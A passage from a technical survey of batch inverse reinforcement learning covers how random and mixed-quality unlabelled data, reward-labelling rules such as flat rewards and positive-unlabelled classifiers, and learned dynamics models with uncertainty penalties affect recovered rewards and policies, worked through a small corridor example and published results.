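The most useful random transitions start on or near the expert's path and try the actions that the expert did not. They remove the default values that would otherwise compete with the expert's choice. Transitions from the states those actions lead to are the next most useful, since the values in state 1 could cause a wrong decision in state 2. If the agent may start away from the path, the learner also needs recorded transitions that lead back to it. With SCIRL's corridor reward, adding the single transition (1, R, 2) to D_E is enough, because it gives R a value of 0.74 in state 1, while L has a default value of 0.

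Starting the random trajectories in many states is a simple way to get this variety. Klein collected the 5,000 random transitions for mountain car in 1,000 trajectories of only five steps. Collecting data this way requires being able to place the system in any state. This is possible with a simulator or a robot arm on a bench, but a car cannot safely start a random trajectory a metre from another vehicle.

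Long random trajectories can be poor training data. Lagoudakis and Parr tested LSPI on a simulated bicycle that has to balance and ride to a goal a kilometre away. In full random trajectories, most samples came after the bicycle had begun to fall beyond recovery, which biased the regression towards those states, so Lagoudakis and Parr cut each trajectory off after 20 steps. The shortened trajectories no longer contained the penalty for falling, so the researchers had to add a reward term based on the bicycle's tilt, and they also rewarded progress towards the goal. In batch IRL, the inferred reward would have to provide these signals.

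Another problem arises when random actions rarely reach the states that matter. Suppose the corridor had 20 states and action L sent the agent back to state 1. An agent that starts in state 1 and acts at random for 19 steps reaches state 20 only if every action is R, which happens on average once in 524,288 attempts. Yet 40 transitions, one for each action in each state, would describe this corridor completely.

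Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this example is typical of the worst case. They ask how many episodes a learner needs if somebody must fix the data-collecting policy before seeing any data. With S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, even the best such policy needs a number of the order of

A^min(S − 1, H) / ε²

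to guarantee a return within ε of the optimum. If the learner can instead draw states and actions directly from a suitable distribution, the number grows only polynomially. Starting from a policy that is already almost optimal does not remove the exponential growth in the worst case. Nor do Xiao and colleagues expect pessimistic algorithms to have a major advantage there.

A batch IRL learner is in a somewhat better position, because the expert has already reached the important states. In the 20-state corridor, an engineer could replay the demonstration up to each state and then take one random action. A few dozen such attempts would probably be more informative than half a million random episodes from state 1. This works only if the engineer can return the system to the expert's states, and it leaves gaps if a single wrong action leads to a large unfamiliar region.

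Xiao and colleagues found that successful tests of batch reinforcement learning almost always use data from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy, which they consider unrealistic. Such data are concentrated on the path a good policy takes and the states beside it, so a method that succeeds with them may fail with the same number of transitions from a purely random policy.

### How much random data is enough

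In a small deterministic problem, suppose each random transition is an independent draw and the rarest of the M missing pairs has probability p. Then n transitions miss at least one of these pairs with probability at most M(1 − p)ⁿ. The corridor has five missing pairs, each with probability 1/8 if states and actions are drawn uniformly, so 35 random transitions bring the risk below 5%. When outcomes are random, the learner needs several records of each pair.

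This calculation usually overestimates how many transitions are needed. The highway problem has 729 states and five actions, and a 95% chance of seeing all 3,645 state-action pairs would take about 41,000 independent transitions. LSPI reached a good policy with 1,000, which can cover at most 27% of the pairs. Many missing pairs do no harm, either because the agent never comes near them or because their default values are too low for the agent to choose them.

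Lagoudakis and Parr measured how LSPI improves with more random data, using a known reward. In their first task, the agent had to balance an inverted pendulum for up to 3,000 steps, and each random episode lasted about six steps before the pendulum fell. Fifty episodes occasionally produced an excellent policy, and a few hundred usually produced a very good one. With 1,000 episodes, the average was about 2,850 steps, and even the worst of the 100 sample sets gave a policy that balanced the pendulum for at least half the time. In the bicycle task, a few sets of 500 episodes were enough to reach the goal, but a 95% success rate took 5,000 episodes. When only some sets of a given size produce a good policy, an engineer with one set cannot tell from its size whether it will.

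Two later papers also vary the amount of additional data, but for other purposes, and neither shows how many random transitions LSPI needs for an inferred reward. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) reports tests with between 10,000 and 1,000,000 random transitions. 10,000 were enough for strong performance, and in some environments the results fluctuated with larger sets. Replacing the random data with expert data made little difference, with average scores of 99.1 for random and 97.2 for expert transitions. However, the method uses these transitions to pretrain a representation of states, which may need much less coverage than a batch computation of Q-values. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) reports tests that vary the quantity and quality of imperfect demonstrations. Its method beat the alternatives in 20 of 24 settings,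 but it selects behaviour worth imitating, which purely random data rarely contain. Klein's pendulum test with up to 3,000 random transitions is more relevant, although the algorithm was still revising its reward as it computed policies.

More data also cannot correct a poor choice of basis functions. Lagoudakis and Parr ran LSPI on a chain of 50 states with 10,000 random samples and a fourth-degree polynomial for each action, and it converged to a suboptimal policy. Larger samples did not help, but ten bell-shaped functions spread along the chain usually produced the optimal policy or one very close to it. With shared basis functions, the regression fits best where samples are most frequent, so adding a large random set from irrelevant states may worsen the estimates along the expert's path. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest reweighting the samples to counter this.

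An engineer can keep the inferred reward fixed, add random transitions in batches and run LSPI after each batch. If the policy still changes in states the agent is likely to visit, more transitions are needed. A sharper test is to add a constant to the reward or subtract one. Where episodes do not end early, this should leave the optimal policy unchanged, so any change shows that the policy depends on default or extrapolated values. In the corridor, LSPI with all eight transitions chooses R in states 2 to 4 whatever the shift, but if any one of the five non-expert transitions is missing, subtracting 0.2 is enough to change that choice. In a large problem, some state-action pairs are always missing and a large enough negative shift will always make one of them attractive, so a shift about as large as the range of the learned reward is a more reasonable test. If the policy does not change,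 the engineer can attribute less of the remaining error to missing transitions and more to the reward or the basis functions.

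## Adding unlabelled data of mixed quality

Random transitions mainly show where actions lead, but unlabelled data can also contain good behaviour. To plan with such data, a learner must assign a reward to every transition. Many methods derive that reward by comparing the unlabelled set with the expert set, so the mix of good and bad behaviour can cause errors in the reward as well as in policy optimisation.

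### Labels taken from the source of the data

The simplest rule gives a reward of 1 to every expert transition and 0 to every other transition. Żołna, Novikov and colleagues call these flat rewards in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020). An earlier method, SQIL, had used them successfully for agents that can interact with their environment. The rewards depend only on which data set a transition came from, but they can still produce sensible behaviour because an agent away from the expert's path gets more reward by returning to it quickly.

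In the corridor, we label the three expert steps with 1 and the five missing transitions with 0. Going right is then worth 10 in states 2, 3 and 4. In state 1, going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.0 and staying for a step is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the optimal policy goes right everywhere. With the same eight transitions, CSI left the two actions in state 1 tied.

Now suppose that the unlabelled set also contains nine copies each of (3, R, 4) and (4, R, 4), recorded by an operator who is as good as the expert. These copies get the label 0, so the average label of each step falls from 1 to 0.1. The step (2, R, 3) keeps its label of 1 because the unlabelled set does not contain it. Staying in state 4 is now worth only 1, while moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 gives a reward of 1 at every second step. In state 3, going left is worth 4.74 and going right is worth 3.94, so the agent keeps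 moving between states 2 and 3, never reaches the goal, and loses the full true return of 8.1.

The added data were flawless, but they did harm because the rule treated them as bad. The policy fails with as few as two unlabelled copies of each step, not only with nine. With one copy, going right in state 3 is still slightly better (5.00 against 4.95).

The copies do damage because they are spread unevenly. If the operator had also contributed nine copies of (2, R, 3), all three expert steps would have an average label of 0.1, and the policy would go right everywhere, as before. But real logs are likely to be uneven. A vehicle fleet records far more cruising than merging, so flat rewards would make competent cruising look worse than competent merging.

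### The log-ratio reward

A classifier can replace the fixed labels with a graded score. We train it to output a number D(s, a) near 1 for expert steps and near 0 for unlabelled ones, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

E_E[ −log D(s, a) ] + E_U[ −log(1 − D(s, a)) ]

where the two averages are over the expert set and the unlabelled set. Let p_E and p_U be the frequencies of a given state-action pair in the two sets. That pair contributes −p_E log D − p_U log(1 − D) to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

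D / (1 − D) = p_E / p_U

so the logarithm of the classifier's odds is log(p_E / p_U). This log-ratio is a natural reward. It is positive for steps that are more common in the expert set and negative for steps that are more common in the unlabelled set.

To see the effect of contamination, suppose that a share η of the unlabelled data is hidden expert behaviour with the same distribution as the demonstrations, and that the rest has distribution p_F. Then p_U = ηp_E + (1 − η)p_F, and

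p_E / p_U = 1 / ( η + (1 − η) p_F / p_E )

The ratio cannot exceed 1/η. If half of the unlabelled data is good, even a step that only experts take has a log-ratio of at most log 2, or 0.69, but the log-ratio of a bad step has no lower limit. This contamination keeps the steps in the same order but shrinks the differences between the highest-ranked ones. That can change the optimal policy, which depends on sums of rewards and not only on their order.

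The order can also change if the hidden expert behaviour is distributed differently from the demonstrations. In the contaminated corridor, (3, R) makes up a third of the expert set and 9 of the 23 unlabelled transitions. Its log-ratio is −0.16, so the classifier treats it as mild evidence against expertise, even though the expert took that step. The ratio for (2, R) is infinite because that step never occurs in the unlabelled set. A common way to avoid infinite ratios is to include the expert data in the unlabelled set, as *DexDICE* (2026) does.

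Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, derive an identity that suggests a different remedy. Let d be the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and for any d,

E_d[ log(p_E / p_U) ] − KL(d, p_U) = −KL(d, p_E)

The first term is the policy's average log-ratio reward, and the second is a penalty for straying from the unlabelled data. The right-hand side does not contain p_U, so a learner that maximises the log-ratio reward with exactly this penalty is matching the expert's visits, however much good behaviour the unlabelled set contains. If the learner changes the strength of the penalty or omits it, that amount matters again. The identity also assumes exact visit frequencies, which a handful of demonstrations cannot supply.

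### Positive-unlabelled learning

Positive-unlabelled learning corrects the classifier itself. It assumes that the expert set contains only good examples and that the unlabelled set mixes good and bad ones. Ideally, we would train the classifier on the expert set and a set of known failures, D_F, with weights η and 1 − η. We have no D_F, but the mixture formula for p_U lets us write the missing term using the sets we do have:

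(1 − η) E_F[ −log(1 − D) ] = E_U[ −log(1 − D) ] − η E_E[ −log(1 − D) ]

The corrected loss is therefore

η E_E[ −log D ] + E_U[ −log(1 − D) ] − η E_E[ −log(1 − D) ]

The last term removes the penalty that the hidden good examples would otherwise cause. The same calculation as before shows that the best output is D = ηp_E / p_U, the probability that such an unlabelled step belongs to the good part of the mixture. If the assumptions hold, a step that only experts take scores 1, no matter how many unlabelled copies there are.

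When p_U is smaller than ηp_E, the loss falls without limit as D approaches 1, so an implementation has to cap the output. This inequality can easily hold when there are few demonstrations, because whatever appears in a small expert set is overrepresented there. In the corridor it holds for (2, R), so we cap that pair's score at 1.

The learner also has to choose η. The table compares two choices with the simpler rules, using the classifier's output D as the reward. Every transition except the three expert steps has a reward of 0.

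| Rule | Reward for (2, R) | Reward for (3, R) and (4, R) | Value of right in state 3 | Value of left in state 3 | True return from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rewards, five missing transitions | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Flat rewards, 18 good copies added | 1 | 0.1 | 3.94 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Ordinary classifier, same data | 1 | 0.46 | 4.60 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 4.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
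| Positive-unlabelled, η = 0.78 | 1 | 0.67 | 6.67 | 6.30 | 8.1 |

The correct share η is 18/23, or 0.78, but any η above about 0.56 fixes the policy. With η = 0.5, the correction is too weak and the agent still shuttles. The scores for (3, R) and (4, R) stay below 1 even with the correct η, because the copies are distributed differently from the demonstrations.

### ORIL

Żołna and colleagues combined these ideas in ORIL (offline reinforced imitation learning). ORIL learns a reward by positive-unlabelled classification of states, uses it to label all the data, and then runs critic-regularised regression, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm. This algorithm imitates a recorded action only if the learned Q-function assigns it a higher value than the policy's own action.

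The main tests used a simulated robot arm that manipulates blocks and learns from camera images. Each of the four tasks had 8,000 episodes, about a quarter of them successful. Żołna and colleagues picked each successful episode as a demonstration with probability 1/16, which gave between 161 and 298 demonstrations per task. They left all the other successes in the unlabelled set, which was therefore heavily contaminated by design. They set η to 0.5 throughout, although the share of successful episodes was much lower.

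On a sliding task, ORIL's average return was 214, compared with 173 for an ordinary classifier with the same safeguards against overfitting and 58 for flat rewards. Cloning the demonstrations had a return of 181, and the same offline algorithm with the true reward had 312. On a banana-stacking task, ORIL (257), the ordinary classifier (232) and flat rewards (208) were closer together, and cloning the demonstrations had a return of 129.

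Żołna and colleagues regard flat rewards as the limit of an overfitted classifier. A network that can memorise every demonstration will score those states 1 and everything else 0, which are the flat rewards the classifier was meant to improve on. To reduce overfitting, they distorted the images during training and trained the classifier on only half of the unlabelled data. They also tried penalising the classifier when it could tell demonstrations from unlabelled episodes by the first ten observations, before any skilled behaviour had occurred. This variant scored 224 on the sliding task but only 178 on the banana task.

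On nine further control tasks with 1 to 53 demonstrations, ORIL beat cloning on five, roughly matched cloning all the data on three, and did worse on one. Żołna and colleagues then doubled the data for four of these tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's score fell by 27% on one task and 13% on another, but held steady or rose slightly on the other two. The score from cloning all the data fell on every task, by up to 37%.

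These results date from 2020 and use three runs per method. They mainly compare ORIL with plain cloning and with simpler versions of it, so they don't show how ORIL would perform against later methods that weight or select non-expert data.

### Label bias against wider coverage

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study a related problem in which a small data set has true rewards and a much larger one has none. They give every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, or whatever the lowest possible reward is. Unlike flat rewards, this rule keeps the true rewards of the labelled steps. In the corridor, the nine unlabelled copies of (4, R, 4) would reduce its reward to 0.1, but no other transition would have a positive reward, so the policy would still go right everywhere.

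Their main theorem bounds the return of the learned policy from below. The bound starts with the return of the policy that would have produced the combined data, adds a term for the improvement that offline learning achieves, and subtracts two errors. One is the reward bias:

1/(1 − γ) × Σ [ d_data(s, a) − d_π(s, a) ] × (1 − f(s, a)) × r(s, a)

Here d_data and d_π are the visit frequencies in the combined data and under the learned policy, and f is the labelled share of the records for each pair. Zero labels understate the reward by (1 − f)r. The other error, from having too few samples, shrinks with the square root of the number of records in each state but grows with 1/(1 − γ)², while the reward bias grows only with 1/(1 − γ). Wrong labels are therefore most likely to be worth accepting in long tasks where labelled data are very scarce.

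The corridor example shows the two sides of this trade-off separately. The five missing transitions add coverage, and labelling them 0 does no harm. The 18 copies add only bias, because the expert set already shows where both steps lead. Yu and colleagues also find that the bias does no additional damage if f is the same for every pair. This fits the case where the copies covered the expert's path evenly and did no harm.

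They tested the method on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy. The scores are averages over ten runs, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels on selected data | True rewards on all data |
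|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Zero labels helped in five of the seven cases and hurt in two, but the two failures have different causes. With medium labelled data and random unlabelled data, true rewards would have raised the score to 38.9, so the zero labels caused the drop to 9.9. With expert and medium data, the score fell to about 65 even when every transition had its true reward. Yu and colleagues attribute that drop to large reward bias, but their own comparison suggests that the added data or the offline algorithm caused it.

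The best results came from unlabelled expert data, even though zero reward labels are least accurate for that data. The offline algorithm stays close to the behaviour in its data, so it can learn a good policy from mostly expert data even when the reward is wrong.

The selected-data column shows a partial remedy. The learner keeps an unlabelled transition only if its estimated value is high compared with the values in the labelled data. This fixed both failures but reduced coverage somewhat.

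Yu and colleagues also compared zero labels with learned reward models. In a maze task for a four-legged robot, zero labels scored 82.7 on a medium maze and 33.1 on a large one, while a reward predictor and two classifiers all scored zero. They argue that zero labels can only underestimate the reward, whereas a learned model sometimes overestimates it, and training then steers the policy toward those errors. Żołna and colleagues instead found that learned rewards beat flat ones. The two results are compatible because Yu and colleagues kept the true rewards on their labelled data, while Żołna and colleagues had no true rewards. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning (2024)* gives a theoretical analysis of learned rewards, in which a reward estimated from the labelled data is used to label the rest.

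### Comparing the expert with the current policy

The methods so far compare the expert with a fixed set of other people's behaviour. Jarboui and Perchet (2021), in *Offline Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for comparing the expert with the policy being learned instead, as many interactive IRL methods do. Their algorithm, CAMERON, alternates between computing a policy offline and training a classifier to separate the expert's steps from those the policy would take.

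The corridor shows why this can help. The shuttling policy alternates between (2, R) and (3, L) and never takes R in state 3 or 4. A classifier that compares the expert with this policy scores (2, R) at 0.39 and the expert's other two steps at 1. Under the new reward, the optimal policy goes right everywhere. The unlabelled copies no longer count against the expert's behaviour, because the current policy did not produce them.

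A batch learner can't run the policy to see what it would do, so Jarboui and Perchet estimate the policy's visits from the recorded data, using a generative network and short simulated runs in a learned model of the dynamics. They mix these estimates in equal parts with the exploratory data.

Jarboui and Perchet tested CAMERON on three simulated robots, with expert data plus a mixture of medium and random data. It beat ORIL on all three and came close to an offline algorithm that had the true reward. When the non-expert data was all random, however, ORIL was slightly ahead on two of the three robots. They attribute this to worse estimates of which states the policy would visit.

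Two details weaken the comparison. Jarboui and Perchet chose the best policy from each run by testing candidates in the true environment, which a real batch learner cannot do. Their printed loss for ORIL also swaps the expert and unlabelled sets in the correction term. This may be a misprint, but if their code contained the same error, the ORIL baseline was weaker than it should have been.

### Flat rewards with a better policy step

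*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise and colleagues, 2025) introduces RISE, a method designed to help robots recover from unfamiliar positions. RISE also uses flat rewards, giving expert steps a reward of 1 and all others 0. An offline algorithm called IDQL learns a Q-function from these rewards and trains a model of the recorded actions. To act, it draws 64 candidate actions from this model and chooses the one with the highest Q-value.

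Huang and colleagues found that the Q-function was often accurate near the data, but that the action model was too narrow to produce the best action. This mattered most where a path in the non-expert data passed close to an expert state without reaching it. RISE widens the action model by penalising sharp changes in behaviour between neighbouring states and by copying actions between similar-looking states in different trajectories.

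The table shows success rates in per cent for six tasks. "Play" data show someone moving objects around without completing the task, and "failed or poor" data come from unsuccessful or clumsy attempts. ILID, the method from *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations*, selects useful non-expert behaviour and imitates it. The last two tasks used a real robot.

| Task | Expert trajectories | Non-expert trajectories | Cloning the expert | ILID | Flat rewards with IDQL | RISE |
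|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece assembly | 200 | 199, play | 14.7 | 43.3 | 16.3 | 70.7 |
| Threading | 200 | 200, play | 17.3 | 20.3 | 9.8 | 22.7 |
| Square peg | 20 | 80, failed or poor | 8.0 | 32.0 | 41.3 | 56 |
| Piece assembly with tipping | 10 | 100, failed or poor | 20.0 | 22.7 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| Lampshade | 225 | 276, play | 17.5 | 57.5 | 10.0 | 82.5 |
| Table leg | 50 | 150, failed or poor | 25.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 |

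IDQL and RISE use the same labels, so the labels can't explain the difference between them. In piece assembly, widening the action model raised the success rate from 16.3% to 70.7%, but it added almost nothing in the version with only ten expert trajectories. In the tasks with play data, the tests started from a wider region than the demonstrations did, which partly explains why cloning did so badly.

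These results are consistent with ORIL's poor scores under flat rewards. Play data rarely contain a completed task, so a label of 0 is mostly right, whereas most of ORIL's successful episodes had the wrong label. Huang and colleagues also ran the trained policy, added its successful attempts to the expert set and its failures to the non-expert set, and retrained. Two rounds raised the success rate from 26.3% to 49.0% in piece assembly and from 20% to 60% with the lampshade. This sorting prevents contamination, but it requires new trials and someone to judge them.

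RISE also has limits that better labels would not remove. Huang and colleagues report cases where the expert and non-expert data do not overlap even after the widening. The user must know which parts of a task need precision, because widening the action model in those parts would make the robot clumsy.

### Rewards based on similarity

One way to avoid mislabelling good data is to ignore its source. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) tests a simple rule in which the reward of a state is minus its distance to the nearest state in the demonstration. An unlabelled copy of an expert step therefore gets the highest reward, 0, like the original.

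The experiments used a single demonstration per data set, the trajectory with the highest true return, and averaged the results over ten runs. On data recorded during a hopper's partial training, the simple rule scored 87.0, compared with 94.7 for the true reward, 65.6 for a more elaborate rule that matches whole trajectories by optimal transport, and 29.8 for cloning. On a mixture of medium and expert hopper data, the simple rule averaged 82.7 but varied widely between runs. A version that also compares the timing of states was more reliable and scored 107.9.

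The corridor shows why timing can matter. The expert visited states 2, 3 and 4, so all three have a reward of 0 and state 1 has a reward of −1. The 18 unlabelled copies cannot change these rewards. But moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 earns as much as going to the goal, so the rewards do not favour the right policy. The timed version compares the agent's first state with the expert's first state, its second with the expert's second, and so on. An agent that is still in state 2 or 3 after the expert has reached state 4 therefore loses reward.

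Dong and colleagues found that timing made only a modest difference offline with one demonstration but mattered more as they added demonstrations. With several demonstrations, a state can be close to some expert state without being on the way to completing the task. The timed rule assumes that the agent moves at about the expert's speed, which may not be true of a cautious or interrupted operator.

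### What known quality adds

So far the learner has had to infer which unlabelled behaviour was good, but people often have some information about this. For example, a hospital knows which of its doctors are specialists, and a driving instructor knows which attempts ended in a collision.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *SPRINQL*, use a ranking of the data into several levels of expertise. Their method first learns a reference reward from comparisons between trajectories. If R(τ) is the sum of the reference rewards along a trajectory, the model assigns the probability

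exp(R(τ_better)) / [ exp(R(τ_better)) + exp(R(τ_worse)) ]

to the known ranking of two trajectories, and training raises this probability. Only the difference between the two sums matters, so any steps that the trajectories share cancel out. A trainee's good steps therefore do not lose reward in a comparison with an expert who took the same steps. A second term in the loss pulls rewards within each level towards one another, which partly offsets this advantage.

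SPRINQL then searches for a Q-function whose implied reward stays close to the reference reward and under which the demonstrators do well, with more weight on the better levels. It also lowers the values of actions the data do not support. The weights come from each level's average reference reward, so the user only has to supply the ranking.

The tests used very little expert data. Three simulated locomotion tasks each had 1,000 expert transitions, about one full trajectory, alongside 10,000 and 25,000 transitions at two lower levels. Three robot-arm tasks each had 100 expert transitions, about two trajectories, alongside 5,000 and 10,000 at the lower levels. SPRINQL averaged 67.7 over the six tasks, where 100 is roughly expert performance. The best alternative, cloning with a fixed weight for each level, averaged 15.4, and cloning the expert data alone averaged 2.7.

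This is strong evidence that rankings help when expert data are scarce, but the comparison gives SPRINQL an advantage. Several of the competing methods accept only one additional data set, so the two lower levels were merged for them and they could not use the ranking between those levels. The lower-quality data also came from adding noise to an expert's actions, which makes the levels more distinct than in most real organisations. SPRINQL needs well-identified levels and, as its developers acknowledge, a large amount of suboptimal data. When the demonstrators' expertise is unknown, *Imitating the Imperfect (2026)* estimates it by repeatedly training a scoring model on its own outputs, but then refines the result through online interaction, which the batch setting does not allow.

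A set of known bad behaviour allows a more direct comparison. ContraDICE, the method in the 2025 paper by Hoang, Mai and colleagues, uses the reward

log(p_good / p_U) − α log(p_bad / p_U)

where α controls how strongly the agent should avoid the bad behaviour. If α is 1, the unlabelled frequencies cancel and the reward becomes log(p_good / p_bad). Hidden good behaviour in the unlabelled set then has no effect on the ideal reward, and the set serves only to show where actions lead. The cost is that the learner needs enough bad examples to estimate their frequencies. ContraDICE normally uses a value of α below 1, which also keeps its optimisation problem convex and so easier to solve.

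### Learning from failed demonstrations

A failed demonstration is rarely wrong in every step. A driver who hits a parked car may have steered well until the last second. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, address this problem with a version of maximum causal entropy IRL called IRLF. Each feature's weight in the reward has two parts: w_D, from the successful demonstrations, and w_F, from the failed ones. In each round, IRLF computes a policy for the current reward and counts its features. It adjusts w_D to bring these counts closer to the successful demonstrations, and sets

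w_F = (policy's feature counts − failed demonstrations' feature counts) / λ

The algorithm penalises a feature that is rarer under the policy than in the failures, and rewards one that is more common. If success and failure share a feature, the difference between the policy and the failures on that feature shrinks as the policy approaches the successful behaviour, so the failures lose their influence on it. The constant λ starts large, so the algorithm almost ignores the failures at first, and then decreases in steps to keep learning stable.

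Suppose a failed run in the corridor visits states 2, 1 and 1, while the current policy visits 2, 3 and 4. Subtracting the failed run's counts from the policy's gives (−2, 0, 1, 1) for states 1 to 4. State 1 therefore gets a penalty, and state 2, which both runs visit once, is unaffected. The expert's data alone could not rule out a reward in state 1, but a single run marked as a failure provides evidence against it.

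Shiarlis and colleagues tested IRLF on a simulated robot that had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. In the first of three scenarios, the failed demonstrations were the complete opposite of the successful ones. In the second, the two overlapped because both reached the target, and in the third, the failed demonstrations showed a danger that the successful ones did not address. With successful and failed demonstrations from five starting states each, IRLF learned better than ordinary IRL in all three scenarios. In the first, it still did better when the number of starting states rose to 2,000 for successful demonstrations and stayed at five for failed ones. Ordinary IRL learned a flat reward around the obstacle, while IRLF learned a low one.

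They also used 47 successful trajectories from a real telepresence robot moving among people. For safety, they recorded the 59 failures in a simulator, deliberately making the robot hit people or stand too close to them. The true reward was unknown, so they fitted separate rewards to the good and bad trajectories and treated these as the truth for testing. IRLF again did better than ordinary IRL on the reward for good behaviour, but the test measures how well a method recovers a fitted reward, not what people would have thought of the robot.

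IRLF needs transition probabilities to compute a new policy and its feature counts in every round, so it is not a complete batch method as SCIRL and ORIL are. For the real robot, with more than 800,000 possible states, Shiarlis and colleagues estimated those probabilities from the successful demonstrations alone.

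## Learning a dynamics model from non-expert data

IRLF's developers estimated the telepresence robot's dynamics from successful demonstrations, but non-expert transitions are often a better source because they also show the results of actions that the expert avoids. A learner can use these transitions to build a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. It can then run all of IRL inside the model by repeatedly simulating the current policy, comparing the result with the demonstrations, adjusting the reward and improving the policy.

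If the learner uses the non-expert data only to learn where actions lead, a good unlabelled step cannot count as evidence against the expert's behaviour, as it can when rewards depend on the source of the data. A model also predicts an outcome for every state and action, though some predictions will be wrong, whereas LSPI has to extrapolate or use a default value for pairs missing from the data.

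### One wrong prediction, two errors

Suppose a learner in the corridor has every transition except (2, L, 1), and its model wrongly predicts that L in state 2 leads straight to state 4. Given the true reward, the learner values L in state 2 at 0.9 × 10 = 9 and R at 8.1, so it chooses L. In the real corridor, the agent goes left to state 1, returns to state 2, goes left again and never reaches the goal, so the policy-optimisation error is 8.1.

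Now suppose the learner has to infer the reward in the same model. The expert went through state 3 although the model contains a shortcut to state 4. If the reward depends only on the state, state 3 must have at least as high a reward as state 4. But the expert then stayed in state 4, so state 3 cannot have a higher reward, and the two must be equal. An agent that optimises such a reward perfectly in the real corridor may alternate between states 3 and 4 and earn 4.26, about half of the expert's 8.1. Correcting the model afterwards would not help, because the inferred reward would still be wrong.

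*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies this kind of failure in general. It calls two transition models exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, as the real and mistaken corridors rank going right and going left. When the set of candidate policies is large, such a pair almost always exists, unless the models rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The paper also proves that some wrong reward would produce the same reversal under the true dynamics, so a bad policy alone is not enough to tell whether the model or the reward was wrong. The theorem shows that reversals exist, but not that an algorithm will find them or that they will do much harm.

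### Penalising uncertain predictions

The usual protection is pessimism: the learner lowers the reward wherever the model is unsure. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the generic form

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate u, the learner typically trains several networks on the same data, called an ensemble, and measures how much their predictions differ. *WOMBET* (2026) explains why this can work. If u is at least as large as the model's actual error for every state and action, a suitably penalised return in the model is a lower bound on the true return. Unfortunately, the learner cannot verify this condition for the pairs that matter most, since it has no data on them.

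In the corridor, let u be 1 for a missing pair and 0 for the rest. The imagined shortcut from state 2 is then worth 9 − λ, so under the true reward the agent prefers R once λ exceeds 0.9. The same penalty corrects both errors, because it also makes the true reward consistent with the expert's choice again.

A stronger penalty can also do harm. Suppose the missing transition is instead (1, R, 2), and the model predicts it correctly by analogy with the other states. For an agent that starts in state 1, leaving is worth 7.29 − λ and staying is worth 0. If λ is above 7.29, the agent stays in state 1 forever because the data cover only staying. Values between 0.9 and 7.29 work in both cases, but we can calculate these limits only because we know the true reward. The limits are proportional to the reward, and a demonstration of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward's scale.

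*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports the same trade-off for a simulated four-legged robot. A stronger penalty narrowed the gap between the reward in the learned model and the reward in the simulator, but also lowered the policy's task reward in the model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservatism*, describe another drawback of caution when a learner can still collect data. A cautious policy keeps returning to states that the model already predicts well, so the model never improves in the surrounding states, where the agent may land after a small disturbance. They add a second policy that explores states where the model is uncertain but from which the main policy can probably recover. A batch learner can't explore, so its non-expert data must already include those recovery states, which no penalty can supply.

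### Offline ML-IRL

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, combine a penalised dynamics model with maximum-likelihood reward learning. Their method, Offline ML-IRL, first trains an ensemble of networks on the available transitions. Each network predicts a normal distribution over the next state, and the penalty for a state and action can be, for example, the largest spread any network predicts. This version of the penalty measures the predicted noise in the outcome, so it may be small even when the prediction is wrong.

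With the model fixed, the method looks for the reward parameters θ that make the expert's recorded actions most probable:

L(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The average is over expert trajectories. In the model, the policy π_θ maximizes the learned reward minus the penalty, plus a bonus for randomness, which makes it a softmax policy.

Finding π_θ exactly for every candidate reward would be slow, so the algorithm alternates between small steps.

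1. Improve the policy for the current reward by running an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, MOPO, for 20 simulated episodes.
2. Pick one expert trajectory and simulate one trajectory of the current policy.
3. Change θ to raise the reward along the expert's trajectory and lower it along the simulated one.

We can calculate the first reward update in the corridor using an exact model, one reward weight per state and no penalty. The reward starts at zero, so the policy is random. Starting from state 2, the policy's expected discounted visits to states 1 to 4 are 2.63, 3.21, 2.29 and 1.87. The expert's are 0, 1, 0.9 and 8.1, assuming the expert stays in state 4. The direction of the update is the expert's visits minus the policy's, (−2.63, −2.21, −1.39, 6.23), so only state 4 gains reward. The learner needs a correct model of where L leads to calculate this, but it doesn't need labels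 for the non-expert transitions.

### What the guarantee covers

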